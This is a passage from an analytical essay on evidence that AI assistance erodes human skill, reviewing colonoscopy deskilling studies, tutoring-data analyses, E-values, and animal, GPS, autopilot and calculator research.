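*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), the analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software mentioned earlier, compares two kinds of maths problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but for a graph problem the student must read and move a plot on the screen. A weaker intake of students or a change in the software should affect both kinds. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school, with no detectable change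 among ten-year-olds. In supervised placement tests, where students could not easily use AI, there was no such fall in response times.

This is strong evidence that students were using AI for the word problems, but the evidence that they learned less is weaker. On supervised questions that the software assigned at random, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. The 95 per cent interval for this fall is 2 to 44 per cent.

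The method assumes that any hidden confounder would affect word problems and graph problems about equally. A general decline in reading would break that assumption, because it would make word problems harder but barely affect graph problems. Rismanchian and colleagues point out that the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85 per cent on unsupervised tests, and they argue that only AI use can explain opposite results on supervised and unsupervised tests. But students who read less well could still copy answers from a chatbot when unsupervised. It would be useful to also compare word problems that chatbots solve easily with equally wordy ones that they usually got wrong at the time.

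### Adding randomness to ordinary use

All of these methods assume something about why people use AI. An employer can rely on a weaker assumption by randomizing a small part of the decision to use it, without keeping anyone away from AI for years.

The firm could switch off the assistant for each engineer on randomly chosen days. Comparing her work on those days with her work on other days would show how much the assistant contributes, but not whether she has lost any skill, because she has used AI for two years either way. To study skill loss, the firm could randomly assign some engineers one AI-free day a week and others one every three months, then test everybody after a year. This would measure the effect of extra practice without AI among people who use it. The firm should choose the days at short notice. Otherwise engineers may save their hard problems for days with the assistant, as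 METR's developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

A firm that has not yet introduced the assistant could use the random rollout described earlier. Teams' reasons for starting early would then no longer affect the difference-in-differences calculation, but with only 40 teams, the early and late groups could still differ noticeably by chance.

People who are free to use AI already can still receive random encouragement. The firm could offer a free premium subscription and an hour of training to half its engineers, chosen by lot. In the puzzle experiment in which Wu and colleagues sold AI help, people used more of it when it cost less, so a subsidy might well work. Suppose 70 per cent of the encouraged engineers come to use the assistant every day, compared with 40 per cent of the rest, and after a year the encouraged group repairs 0.15 fewer faults on the ten-fault test.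 The encouragement changed the behaviour of 30 per cent of the group, so the estimated effect on those engineers is

0.15 / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.5 faults.

The analysis compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used the assistant, which preserves the benefit of choosing at random who gets the offer. It assumes that the offer affects debugging only by increasing AI use, so the estimate would be wrong if the training hour also taught people to trace faults. It also assumes that nobody uses AI less because of the offer. The result applies only to people whom a subsidy can persuade to use the assistant, not to enthusiasts who would have used it anyway.

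When encouragement changes AI use by only 30 percentage points, a study needs about eleven times as many people as it would if everyone followed their assignment. Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 would then take roughly 4,400 engineers per group instead of 393. One firm could not supply that many, but a company that sells an AI assistant could easily recruit them by offering discounts to randomly chosen customers and inviting customers with and without the discount to take a test a year later.

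### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Where no randomness is available, researchers can at least calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to account for their result. The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a measure of this in 2017, the *E-value*. It starts from the *risk ratio*, RR, which is the share of users with a bad outcome divided by the share of non-users with it. For a risk ratio above 1,

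E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If the risk ratio is below 1, the researcher first replaces it with its inverse, 1/RR.

Suppose 30 per cent of engineers who use an assistant fail to repair a fault within an hour, compared with 20 per cent of those who do not. The risk ratio is 1.5, and the E-value is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5), or about 2.37. A confounder such as dislike of debugging could explain the whole difference if it were 2.37 times as common among users as among non-users and made failure 2.37 times as likely. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

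Users could fail more often than non-users even if the assistant had no effect. In an invented example, every user dislikes debugging, as do 42 per cent of non-users. Engineers who dislike it fail 30 per cent of the time and the others 12.7 per cent, whether or not they use AI. Users therefore fail 30 per cent of the time and non-users 20 per cent.

Researchers should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1. If the interval started at 1.1, that E-value would be 1.43, so a much weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

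Critics object that the E-value adds no information to the risk ratio, so a careless survey and a careful study with the same risk ratio get the same E-value. Readers may also take a large E-value as proof that confounding is not a problem. Whether 2.37 is large depends on the setting. Dislike of debugging could easily be more than twice as common among heavy AI users if engineers were free to choose whether to use AI, but this would be very unlikely if their firm had given out licences alphabetically.

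The calculation can also overstate or understate the danger from confounding. The example depended on every user disliking debugging. If 71 per cent of users and 30 per cent of non-users disliked it, the two links would be just as strong, but the confounder would produce a risk ratio of only about 1.4. Several weak confounders may together produce a risk ratio that none of them could produce alone. The E-value also doesn't account for people who did not answer the survey or who misreported their AI use.

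The E-value even depends on whether the researcher describes the outcome as failure or success. In the same example, 70 per cent of users and 80 per cent of non-users succeed. The risk ratio for success is 0.875 and its inverse is 1.14, so the same data give an E-value of 1.55 instead of 2.37.

The E-value for a small loss of skill will nearly always be low. A common approximation converts a standardised effect of d = 0.2 into a risk ratio of about 1.2, which gives an E-value of 1.69. Confounding by fairly ordinary differences in motivation or workload could be that strong. A researcher who finds such a loss gains little from reporting an E-value, and would do better to measure motivation and workload directly or to randomise some part of the exposure.

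## A worked case: detection rates after AI-assisted colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals do worse without AI after getting used to it comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), to whom van de Sande and colleagues were responding, found that doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after the centres introduced it. Adenomas can turn into cancer, so a real fall of this size could harm patients. But studies in Japan and Norway found no such fall, and in another Polish study, doctors who had trained with AI did better without it than doctors who had not trained with it.

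### What the study compared

The AI marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Polyps are growths on the bowel lining, some of which are adenomas. The four centres started using the AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations from about three months before its introduction with those from about three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before the introduction and 145 of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

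The centres were also taking part in a randomised trial, which can make this result look stronger than it is. After the AI arrived, the days on which it was switched on were randomly chosen, so comparing days with and without it is reasonably fair. The detection rate was 25.3 per cent with AI and 22.4 per cent without, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But the deskilling result compares two periods, and patients were not randomly assigned to autumn or winter. Anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall.

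The detection rate on AI days is a reason to doubt that AI use caused the decline. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it in the autumn. If they had only come to depend on the AI, switching it on should have brought the rate back to at least 28.4 per cent. An influx of patients with fewer adenomas would lower the rate on days with and without AI. But so would doctors searching less carefully all the time, so this pattern doesn't rule out AI use as a cause.

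### Other explanations for the fall

The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent. Doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 per cent of younger ones, and in 30 per cent of men and 23 per cent of women. The drop in age would therefore lower the detection rate by about one percentage point, and the larger share of men would raise it by about half a point. Adjusting for both made almost no difference to the result.

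The reason for the examination may matter more, but the researchers did not know it for 37 per cent of patients. Detection rates differed by reason in the Norwegian data in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 per cent of patients under surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, compared with 30 per cent of those who came because of symptoms.

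Workload may have changed too. The Polish study includes 795 examinations from before the introduction of AI and 1,382 from after it, counting those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have been less urgent cases with fewer adenomas. Busier doctors may also inspect the bowel faster, and the study has no record of inspection times. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission.

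Workload may have increased less than it appears. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations from the period before they introduced AI. Such similar numbers are unlikely to have arisen by chance. If the researchers aimed for about 200 from each centre, the totals are a poor measure of how busy the doctors were.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Detection rates from Polish centres that had no AI that winter would have helped to test for the effects of season and the screening suspension, and would have allowed Budzyń and colleagues to use the difference-in-differences method.

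The fall was also very uneven. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the overall shortfall, so a change in the patients sent to a few doctors could have greatly affected the result. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they started highest. This could be because a centre with an unusually high rate in one period has often been lucky and tends to fall back in the next, though UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* takes it as a sign that top performers are most at risk. Luck of this kind explains the overall fall less well, because the researchers did not choose the centres for their high rates.

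Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. After AI was introduced, they still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it. Specialists with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months while getting that much practice. A change of habit is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they had AI help, and Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter about the Polish study, suggest that doctors start to wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. A doctor who keeps this habit when working without AI will miss adenomas that she would recognise if she looked straight at them. This is just as bad for the patient, but a habit may be much easier to correct than a lost skill.

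The number of *advanced adenomas*, which are larger or look closer to cancer under the microscope, that doctors found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. This suggests that the adenomas they missed were mostly small, but it is weak reassurance because the interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.03, so the true number could have fallen by almost half.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

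The risk ratio is 22.4 / 28.4, or about 0.79. The formula in the previous section gives an E-value of 1.86. An unmeasured trait could explain the whole fall if it were 1.86 times as common among patients before the introduction as after it, and made doctors 1.86 times as likely to find an adenoma. The confidence limit closest to no effect is 0.94, which has an E-value of only 1.31.

Doctors were 2.4 times as likely to find an adenoma in patients aged 60 or over as in younger patients, so some traits do predict adenomas strongly. If an unrecorded trait, such as a previous polyp, predicted them as well as age does, the share of patients with that trait would have had to drop from about 65 to 37 per cent within a few months to explain the whole fall in detection. That would be a surprisingly large change, even with the screening programme suspended. But a drop from 65 to 58 per cent would be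 enough to make the result compatible with no effect, and the share of women fell by about that much between the two periods.

Confounding could therefore easily account for part of the six points, and several modest changes in patients and workload could together account for all six. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues fairly describe the study as designed to generate hypotheses rather than provide definitive conclusions.

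### Three years in a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found the opposite. They followed a single centre, which had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, from January 2021 to December 2023. They matched 2,356 patients who had AI-assisted examinations with 2,356 similar patients who did not. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. The researchers tracked the doctors' performance with a running total that rises when doctors find adenomas more often than expected and falls when they find them less often.

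Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25 per cent before the AI was introduced kept improving in their unassisted examinations. The others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also contrasts these results with a fall in detection rates in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists". That description is wrong, because all 19 Polish doctors were highly experienced.

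Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. If experience alone would have raised a doctor's detection rate by five points and AI use reduced that gain to two, the study would still show an improvement. Matching makes the patients with and without AI similar, but it does not solve this problem because every doctor in the study had used AI.

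More worryingly, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) reports that, in the same data, doctors detected more high-grade adenomas, the kind closest to cancer, in the group without AI than in the group with it, and invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. Henry and East suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths and cause them to overlook dangerous ones.

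In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues confirm the percentages, which are 4.6 without AI and 3.0 with it for high-grade adenomas, and 1.8 and 0.7 for cancers. They also give the counts, which are less alarming. There were 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, and 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. Each group had 2,356 patients, so 79 is 3.4 per cent, not 4.6, and the per-patient difference in high-grade adenomas is very small. The reported percentages make sense if they are shares of all the growths that doctors found. AI adds many tiny growths to that total, which lowers the share of dangerous ones even if doctors miss none of them.

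The difference in cancers remains, and chance alone would produce one that large only about 4 per cent of the time. Okumura and colleagues reply that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so doctors would probably have seen them with or without AI, and that the two groups of patients must have differed in some way that matching did not correct. This is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it weakens their study, because if matching left one group with nearly twice as many cancers as the other, it may have left other differences too.

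### Taking the AI away, and training with it

Pedersen and colleagues tested how well doctors detect polyps after they stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The outcome was the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
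|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before. But for the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall of about five points, close to the Polish estimate. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The Norwegian measure also counts only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it would not detect the same decline if the Polish doctors missed mainly smaller adenomas.

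The less experienced doctors were, on average, 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, but not between their patients, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same in both phases. AI may have done no harm, or it may have held back improvement the doctors would otherwise have made. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison group that learned without AI.

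*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who trained with AI and three who trained without it at a Polish hospital, using each doctor's first 1,000 unassisted examinations after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, and the others in 30.3 per cent. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly. The AI-trained doctors did take almost a minute longer per examination, although 38 per cent of the times were missing.

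This result is less certain than the 6,000 examinations make it look, because the study compares only three doctors with three others, and nobody assigned them to their training at random. If doctors' true detection rates vary with a standard deviation of five points, two groups of three will often differ by four or five points even when their training makes no difference. The study is useful evidence that training with AI need not prevent doctors from developing the skill, but it can't establish that AI makes them better.

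### How the designs could produce opposite answers

| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Unassisted detection |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Between AI days, in the first three months | Fell by 6.0 points |
| Okumura and colleagues | Alongside AI use, over three years | Did not decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues | After giving up AI | No significant change |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | After training with AI | About 5 points higher than after training without it |

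Unusual events, such as the suspension of a screening programme, can distort the results of a short study. A long study is less exposed to them but gives doctors time to improve, which can hide a loss of skill. Testing doctors on days without AI that fall between days with it will detect a lapse in attention that may disappear after months without AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such a recovery explains why they found no loss.

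All four results are consistent with a temporary lapse in searching that mainly affects small adenomas, but also with no harm at all, if a change in patients caused the fall in detection in Poland. In their reply to Henry and East, Okumura and colleagues also cite a retrospective study by Takasu and colleagues (2025), and conclude that studies of this question differ too much in period, population and method to give a definite answer. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is weak, but a lapse in vigilance on days without AI remains a real possibility.

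### Whether a six-point fall would matter

Each one-point rise in the detection rate is associated with about a 3 per cent lower risk that a patient later develops bowel cancer. This is the usual estimate, from a 2014 study by Corley and colleagues, as given in an abstract in *Sixth Annual Mediclinic Middle East Research Conference*. At that rate, a six-point fall would raise the risk by about 20 per cent, and the Polish interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points corresponds to an increase of 5 to 38 per cent. If five patients in 1,000 would otherwise develop cancer after a colonoscopy, a 20 per cent increase means one more cancer per 1,000 unassisted examinations.

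This calculation assumes that a change in one doctor's detection rate affects the risk as much as an equal difference in rates between doctors. Henry and East think the link exists because doctors with high rates inspect the bowel lining more thoroughly. AI can raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas already on the screen, without making anyone more thorough. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers 17,604 routine procedures, doctors found adenomas in 29.5 per cent of patients when using AI and 27.3 per cent without it, but AI did not increase the detection of advanced adenomas. Zhou cites pooled trials in which AI did slightly increase the detection of advanced growths, from 11.5 to 12.7 per cent.

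A drop of one percentage point in the detection rate could therefore matter more than a gain of the same size. If doctors find fewer adenomas without AI because they have stopped searching carefully, they may miss dangerous growths as well as tiny ones. According to Zhou, the American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation for or against AI in colonoscopy because the evidence about its effect on cancer and deaths is so uncertain.

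### How much unassisted work would cancel the benefit

A hospital has to weigh any loss on days without AI against the gain on days with it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If u is the share of examinations that doctors do without AI, the average change in the detection rate is

8.1 × (1 − u) − 6.0 × u.

The average gain from AI is zero when u, the share of examinations done without it, is 8.1 / (8.1 + 6.0), or about 57 per cent. AI therefore improves detection overall if doctors do less than about 57 per cent of their examinations without it. A hospital that uses AI in 95 per cent of examinations would gain about 7.4 percentage points on average, even if its doctors' detection rate fell by six points whenever AI was off.

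The answer depends heavily on the gain. In many trials, the doctors in the comparison group may have been using AI on other patients. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if this had already lowered those doctors' unassisted detection, the trials would exaggerate the gain. If the doctors had lost the full 6.0 points, the true gain would be only 2.1, and the break-even share would fall to about 26 per cent. Zhou objects that nobody can support this idea without checking whether the comparison doctors in each trial had used AI.

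| Assumption | Gain with AI (points) | Loss without AI (points) | Break-even share of unassisted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled trials and Polish estimate | 8.1 | 6.0 | 57% |
| Smallest loss in the Polish interval | 8.1 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Largest loss in the Polish interval | 8.1 | 10.5 | 44% |
| Each point gained prevents half as much cancer as each point lost | 4.05 | 6.0 | 40% |
| Gain seen in the 17,604 routine procedures | 2.2 | 6.0 | 27% |
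| Trial comparison groups had also lost 6.0 points | 2.1 | 6.0 | 26% |

Doctors worked without AI in 31 per cent of the 17,604 routine procedures. If their detection rate fell by six percentage points in those procedures, AI would have slightly lowered their overall rate. A three-month trial at Zhou's hospital found no significant benefit from AI, and if the true gain is zero, any drop in unassisted detection would leave the hospital worse off.

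An average gain can also hide a loss for some patients. Suppose a doctor works four days a week at a hospital with AI and one day at a small clinic without it. Only 20 per cent of her examinations are unassisted, so her patients as a group benefit under every assumption in the table. But the clinic's patients are always examined without AI, and if her searching has become less careful, she will miss more of their adenomas.

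## Animal experiments and earlier technologies as indirect evidence

The colonoscopy studies cover fewer than 100 doctors doing one task for at most three years. Decades of research on related questions provide indirect evidence about AI, both from animals, whose practice researchers can control, and from people who use satellite navigation, autopilots or calculators.

No animal experiment appears to test anything close to AI assistance, in which an assistant takes a request in words and returns finished work that the user can check, question or copy. Animal experiments can therefore support only a mechanism, such as learning less about things one doesn't need to use. We can't use them to estimate how many faults the engineer would fail to repair after two years with an assistant.

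The nearest equivalent to a person relying on AI may be an animal that lets a companion do the work. Benjamin Pettit and other zoologists at Oxford released homing pigeons alone, then four times as a flock, then alone again. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For homing pigeons, it takes speed to lead*, the birds that had led the flock improved most. But the researchers didn't assign birds to lead. The leaders were the faster fliers, and they may have learned more for a reason other than leading. In an earlier experiment, which Pettit explained in an interview with the University of Oxford, inexperienced pigeons that flew repeatedly with an experienced partner learned the route about as well as pigeons that flew alone.

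Animals that rely on others may also differ from the start. Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017), in *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, found that great tits that were slow to learn a feeding task were more likely to rely on food other birds had uncovered. Surveys of AI users have the same problem of reverse causation, since people with weaker skills may use AI more.

### Rats that follow an obvious landmark

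In the Morris water maze, a rat swims around a pool until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. It has to learn the platform's position from objects around the pool. If one landmark is much more obvious than the rest, the rat may learn little about the others and search poorly when the experimenter removes the obvious one. Psychologists call this *overshadowing*. In *blocking*, a related effect, an animal that has already learned to rely on one cue learns little about a second cue added later. *Understanding the role of distance, direction and cue salience* reports that researchers have found both effects in the water maze.

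The assistant would correspond to the obvious landmark, and the structure of the program to the layout of the room. The analogy fits the engineer's new colleague better than the engineer, because both effects concern what an animal fails to learn while an easier cue is present, not what it forgets.

The comparison also fails because the rat still has to find its own way to the platform, while the assistant can complete the whole repair. Unlike a landmark, an assistant can also explain how the program works.

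Other experiments have found no such interference. *Shape Shifting* describes rats that looked for food in one corner of a rectangular arena with a different landmark in each corner. The landmarks were the better guide, because diagonally opposite corners have the same shape. After the experimenters removed the landmarks, the rats still favoured the correct corner and its diagonal opposite, so they had learned the arena's shape anyway.

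A rat may search poorly after a landmark disappears even if it did learn. *Learned predictiveness training modulates biases towards using boundary or landmark cues* points out that removing a large cue makes the whole place look different, which can lower performance by itself. Trials that suddenly take away an AI assistant could mislead in the same way, which is a good reason to take something away from the comparison group too, as Grace Liu and colleagues did when they removed that group's sidebar of worked examples.

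Researchers can also run this experiment on people. In *Landmark Distance Impacts the Overshadowing Effect in Spatial Learning*, Deery and Commins (2023) had healthy adults search a virtual water maze with one landmark near the goal and another further away. The participants relied on the near landmark and seem to have ignored the far one completely. But *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* reports no blocking in adults when the landmarks were equally far from the goal. An easy cue can therefore reduce learning in people too, but it doesn't always.

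### Maps and habits in the rat brain

Packard and McGaugh (1996) trained rats in a cross-shaped maze. The rats always started from the same arm and found food in the same side arm, so they could learn either where the food was or which way to turn. To find out which they had learned, the researchers started each rat from the opposite arm. A rat that remembered the place would go to the usual side arm, and a rat that repeated its usual turn would end up in the other one.

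After a week of training, most rats went to the place, but after another week, most repeated the turn. Just before each test, the researchers had injected some rats with a drug that briefly silenced either the hippocampus, which supports map-like memory, or the caudate nucleus, which supports habits. Silencing the hippocampus removed the preference for the place in the first test. Silencing the caudate nucleus made rats go to the place again in the second test, so they still knew where the food was even though they had been acting out of habit.

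A habit can therefore keep people from using knowledge they still have. If the engineer always starts by pasting the error message into the assistant, she may do badly on her first day without it and still know how to trace a fault. The colonoscopy results could have a similar explanation, if the doctors got used to waiting for the software's marks.

However, the rats developed their habit by practising the same route without help. The engineer meets different faults every day, and nobody has shown that debugging depends on these two brain regions in the same way. Even in rats, habit doesn't always take over. Goodman (2021) concludes in *Place vs. Response Learning* that the outcome depends on the amount of training, what the animal can see and how emotionally aroused it is.

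### Rewards for hard and easy work

The psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed that effort becomes rewarding in itself if rewards repeatedly follow it. He called this *learned industriousness*. *Training Willpower* describes how his team tested the idea in animals and people from the 1970s to the 1990s. In early studies cited in *The pleasure of effort*, rats and children rewarded for a hard task later persisted longer than those rewarded for an easy one.

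An assistant that produces good results for little effort resembles the easy task, which could help explain why people who had just used AI skipped more fraction problems. But comparing hard and easy training can't show whether the easy task reduced persistence or the hard task increased it. Only the first would count as harm, and the researchers would need an untrained third group to detect it.

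The engineer, unlike a laboratory rat, has also had ten years of rewards for difficult work. *The pleasure of effort* describes newer experiments in which researchers measured people's effort from their cardiovascular activity and rewarded it regardless of performance. Those people were then more willing to take on demanding tasks. Such experiments are a better starting point for research on AI than more work with rats.

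### Five checks before applying an animal result to people

1. **Is the mechanism the same?** The animal should lose the same kind of practice as the AI user. A rat with a landmark loses some practice at using other cues, but it still makes every decision about where to swim.
2. **Are the dose and duration comparable?** Maze training usually takes days or weeks. A month is a much larger part of a rat's life than of a person's, but there is no accepted way to convert maze trials into hours with an assistant.
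3. **Is the age comparable?** A result from adult animals says little about children who are still learning to read, and a result from very young animals says little about an experienced engineer.
4. **Does the outcome have a human counterpart?** Finding a hidden platform resembles finding one's way around a town. It has little in common with repairing a program.
5. **Was the study well run?** The researchers should have assigned animals to groups at random and scored them without knowing which group each was in. Readers should also ask whether similar experiments that found nothing went unpublished.

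Publication bias is a bigger problem in small studies. With ten rats in each group, a difference has to reach about d = 0.94 to be statistically significant. If journals publish mostly significant results, the published effects will be large even when the true effect is small.

For the question about the engineer, all three lines of experiment fail the dose check, and the two maze experiments also fail the outcome check. Animal studies of anaesthetics do better on the first check because researchers can give young animals the same drugs that children receive. Even an experiment that passed all five checks would only make harm in people more plausible, and its effect size would still apply only to rats.

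### Satellite navigation

Drivers who use GPS follow one instruction after another, much as the rats repeated a learned turn. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) studied whether such drivers become worse at navigating without GPS. They tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, using virtual mazes adapted from mazes for mice and rats. The participants also estimated how many hours they had used GPS in their lives.

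People who had used GPS more noticed fewer landmarks (a correlation of −0.26) and drew poorer maps of the maze (−0.22). Dahmani and Bohbot report 33 correlations between three measures of GPS use and 11 outcomes, and count nine as significant, all linking more GPS use to worse results. But they used one-tailed intervals, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to pass an ordinary two-sided test, and only one of the 33 does, while one or two would be expected to pass by chance alone.

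People who navigate badly may use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because heavy users did not rate their sense of direction as worse, but these ratings predicted performance poorly. In one maze, they had no significant correlation with any score. In the other, people who rated themselves highly did slightly worse on part of the test. Someone could therefore navigate badly, use GPS for that reason and still believe their sense of direction was fine.

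Thirteen of the participants returned about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more in map drawing, with a correlation of −0.52. But 13 people are far too few to estimate this reliably, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.85 to 0.12, which includes zero. The follow-up was also unplanned, and many of the other participants had moved away or could not be reached. The data do not support the paper's suggestion that extensive GPS use caused the decline, but they are a good reason to run a larger study.

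In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use correlated at −0.18 with knowledge of the surroundings (interval −0.28 to −0.08), so it accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences between people in that knowledge. It correlated at −0.25 with people's ratings of their own sense of direction.

The results of the experiments in the review are less consistent than those of the surveys. Six experiments compared how much people learned about a place when they used GPS and when they used a map, directions or no help. Two found that GPS users learned less, two found that they learned more on at least one measure, and two found no difference. GPS users did better in most of the experiments that tested how well people found their way, but nearly all of these tested people while the GPS was on.

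Only two of the 23 studies followed people over time. One was Dahmani and Bohbot's. The other, *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses* (Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues, 2018), gave 17 people glasses that displayed GPS directions and compared them with 16 people who walked without GPS. After three months, the change in ability to navigate a virtual city without a map did not differ significantly between the groups. Brain scans suggested weaker links between the hippocampus and other regions in the GPS group, but the researchers ran more than 100 tests without correcting for the number and call this analysis exploratory.

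The study was too small to rule out a modest loss, and participants used the GPS for only 33 hours on average. The researchers also assigned people partly by their willingness to wear the device, not at random.

### Pilots and autopilots

Airline pilots are a closer match for the engineer, because they are experienced professionals who handed over part of a skilled job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, and only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off.

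The pilots' physical control of the aircraft was mostly intact. On the way to the airport, without the autopilot or the display that shows how to steer, they went off course in one of 48 assignments and strayed from the assigned altitude in five. With the automation on, they made no course errors and one altitude error.

The pilots did much worse when they had to work out where they were and what came next. Without the navigation computer, seven of the 16 misplaced the point where a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors the researchers recorded. None of them had been practising this older way of navigating.

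The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter failed, every pilot remarked on it, but five did not check the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their altitude.

Casner and colleagues compare these results with a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their physical control held up well, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly. The 1971 study is better evidence of forgetting because it tested the same people before and after the break. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores and no comparison group, so some of their pilots may never have been good at diagnosing failed instruments. The pilots may also have expected a warning that never came, which would be automation bias rather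 than a lost skill.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 pilots from a European airline fly an approach by hand in a simulator. The airline selected the pilots at random, so the sample was not made up of confident volunteers. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reports that short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous month, while long-haul pilots had made between two and four.

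The two groups flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the much heavier A340, and Haslbeck and colleagues accept that this could have affected the results. The airline also did not assign pilots to long-haul or short-haul work at random. More importantly, long-haul pilots land less often mainly because their flights are longer. The study is therefore good evidence that pilots need recent practice to fly accurately by hand, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the autopilot.

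Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues report in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* that seven of 27 long-haul captains flew outside the limits that pilots must stay within to keep their licence, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains were also 20 years older on average. The study probably includes many of the same pilots as *Flying the Needles*, so it does not independently confirm that paper's findings.

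Allowing people to practise may not be enough to prevent such losses. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off alerts in the airline's monitoring data. An engineer whose employer tracks how quickly she finishes each task has a similar reason to keep using an AI assistant.

### Calculators in schools

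The calculator studies found little harm. Most compared classes that used calculators in maths lessons with classes that did not. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* reviewed 34 studies and found that calculator users did better at computation, especially when they could also use the calculator in the test. The results from tests without calculators are more relevant to whether skills weaken.

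*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined 53 studies. Pupils tested without calculators had mixed results, but overall there was no sign that calculators had held back their skills. An earlier review by Hembree and Dessart found that average pupils who used calculators generally did better at computation and problem solving, even though many of the studies did not allow calculators in the exam. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, where calculator users were slightly worse at computation but better at problem solving. Children of that age are still learning written arithmetic, so calculators may have replaced practice they needed, but one small exception among so many grades and outcomes could also be chance.

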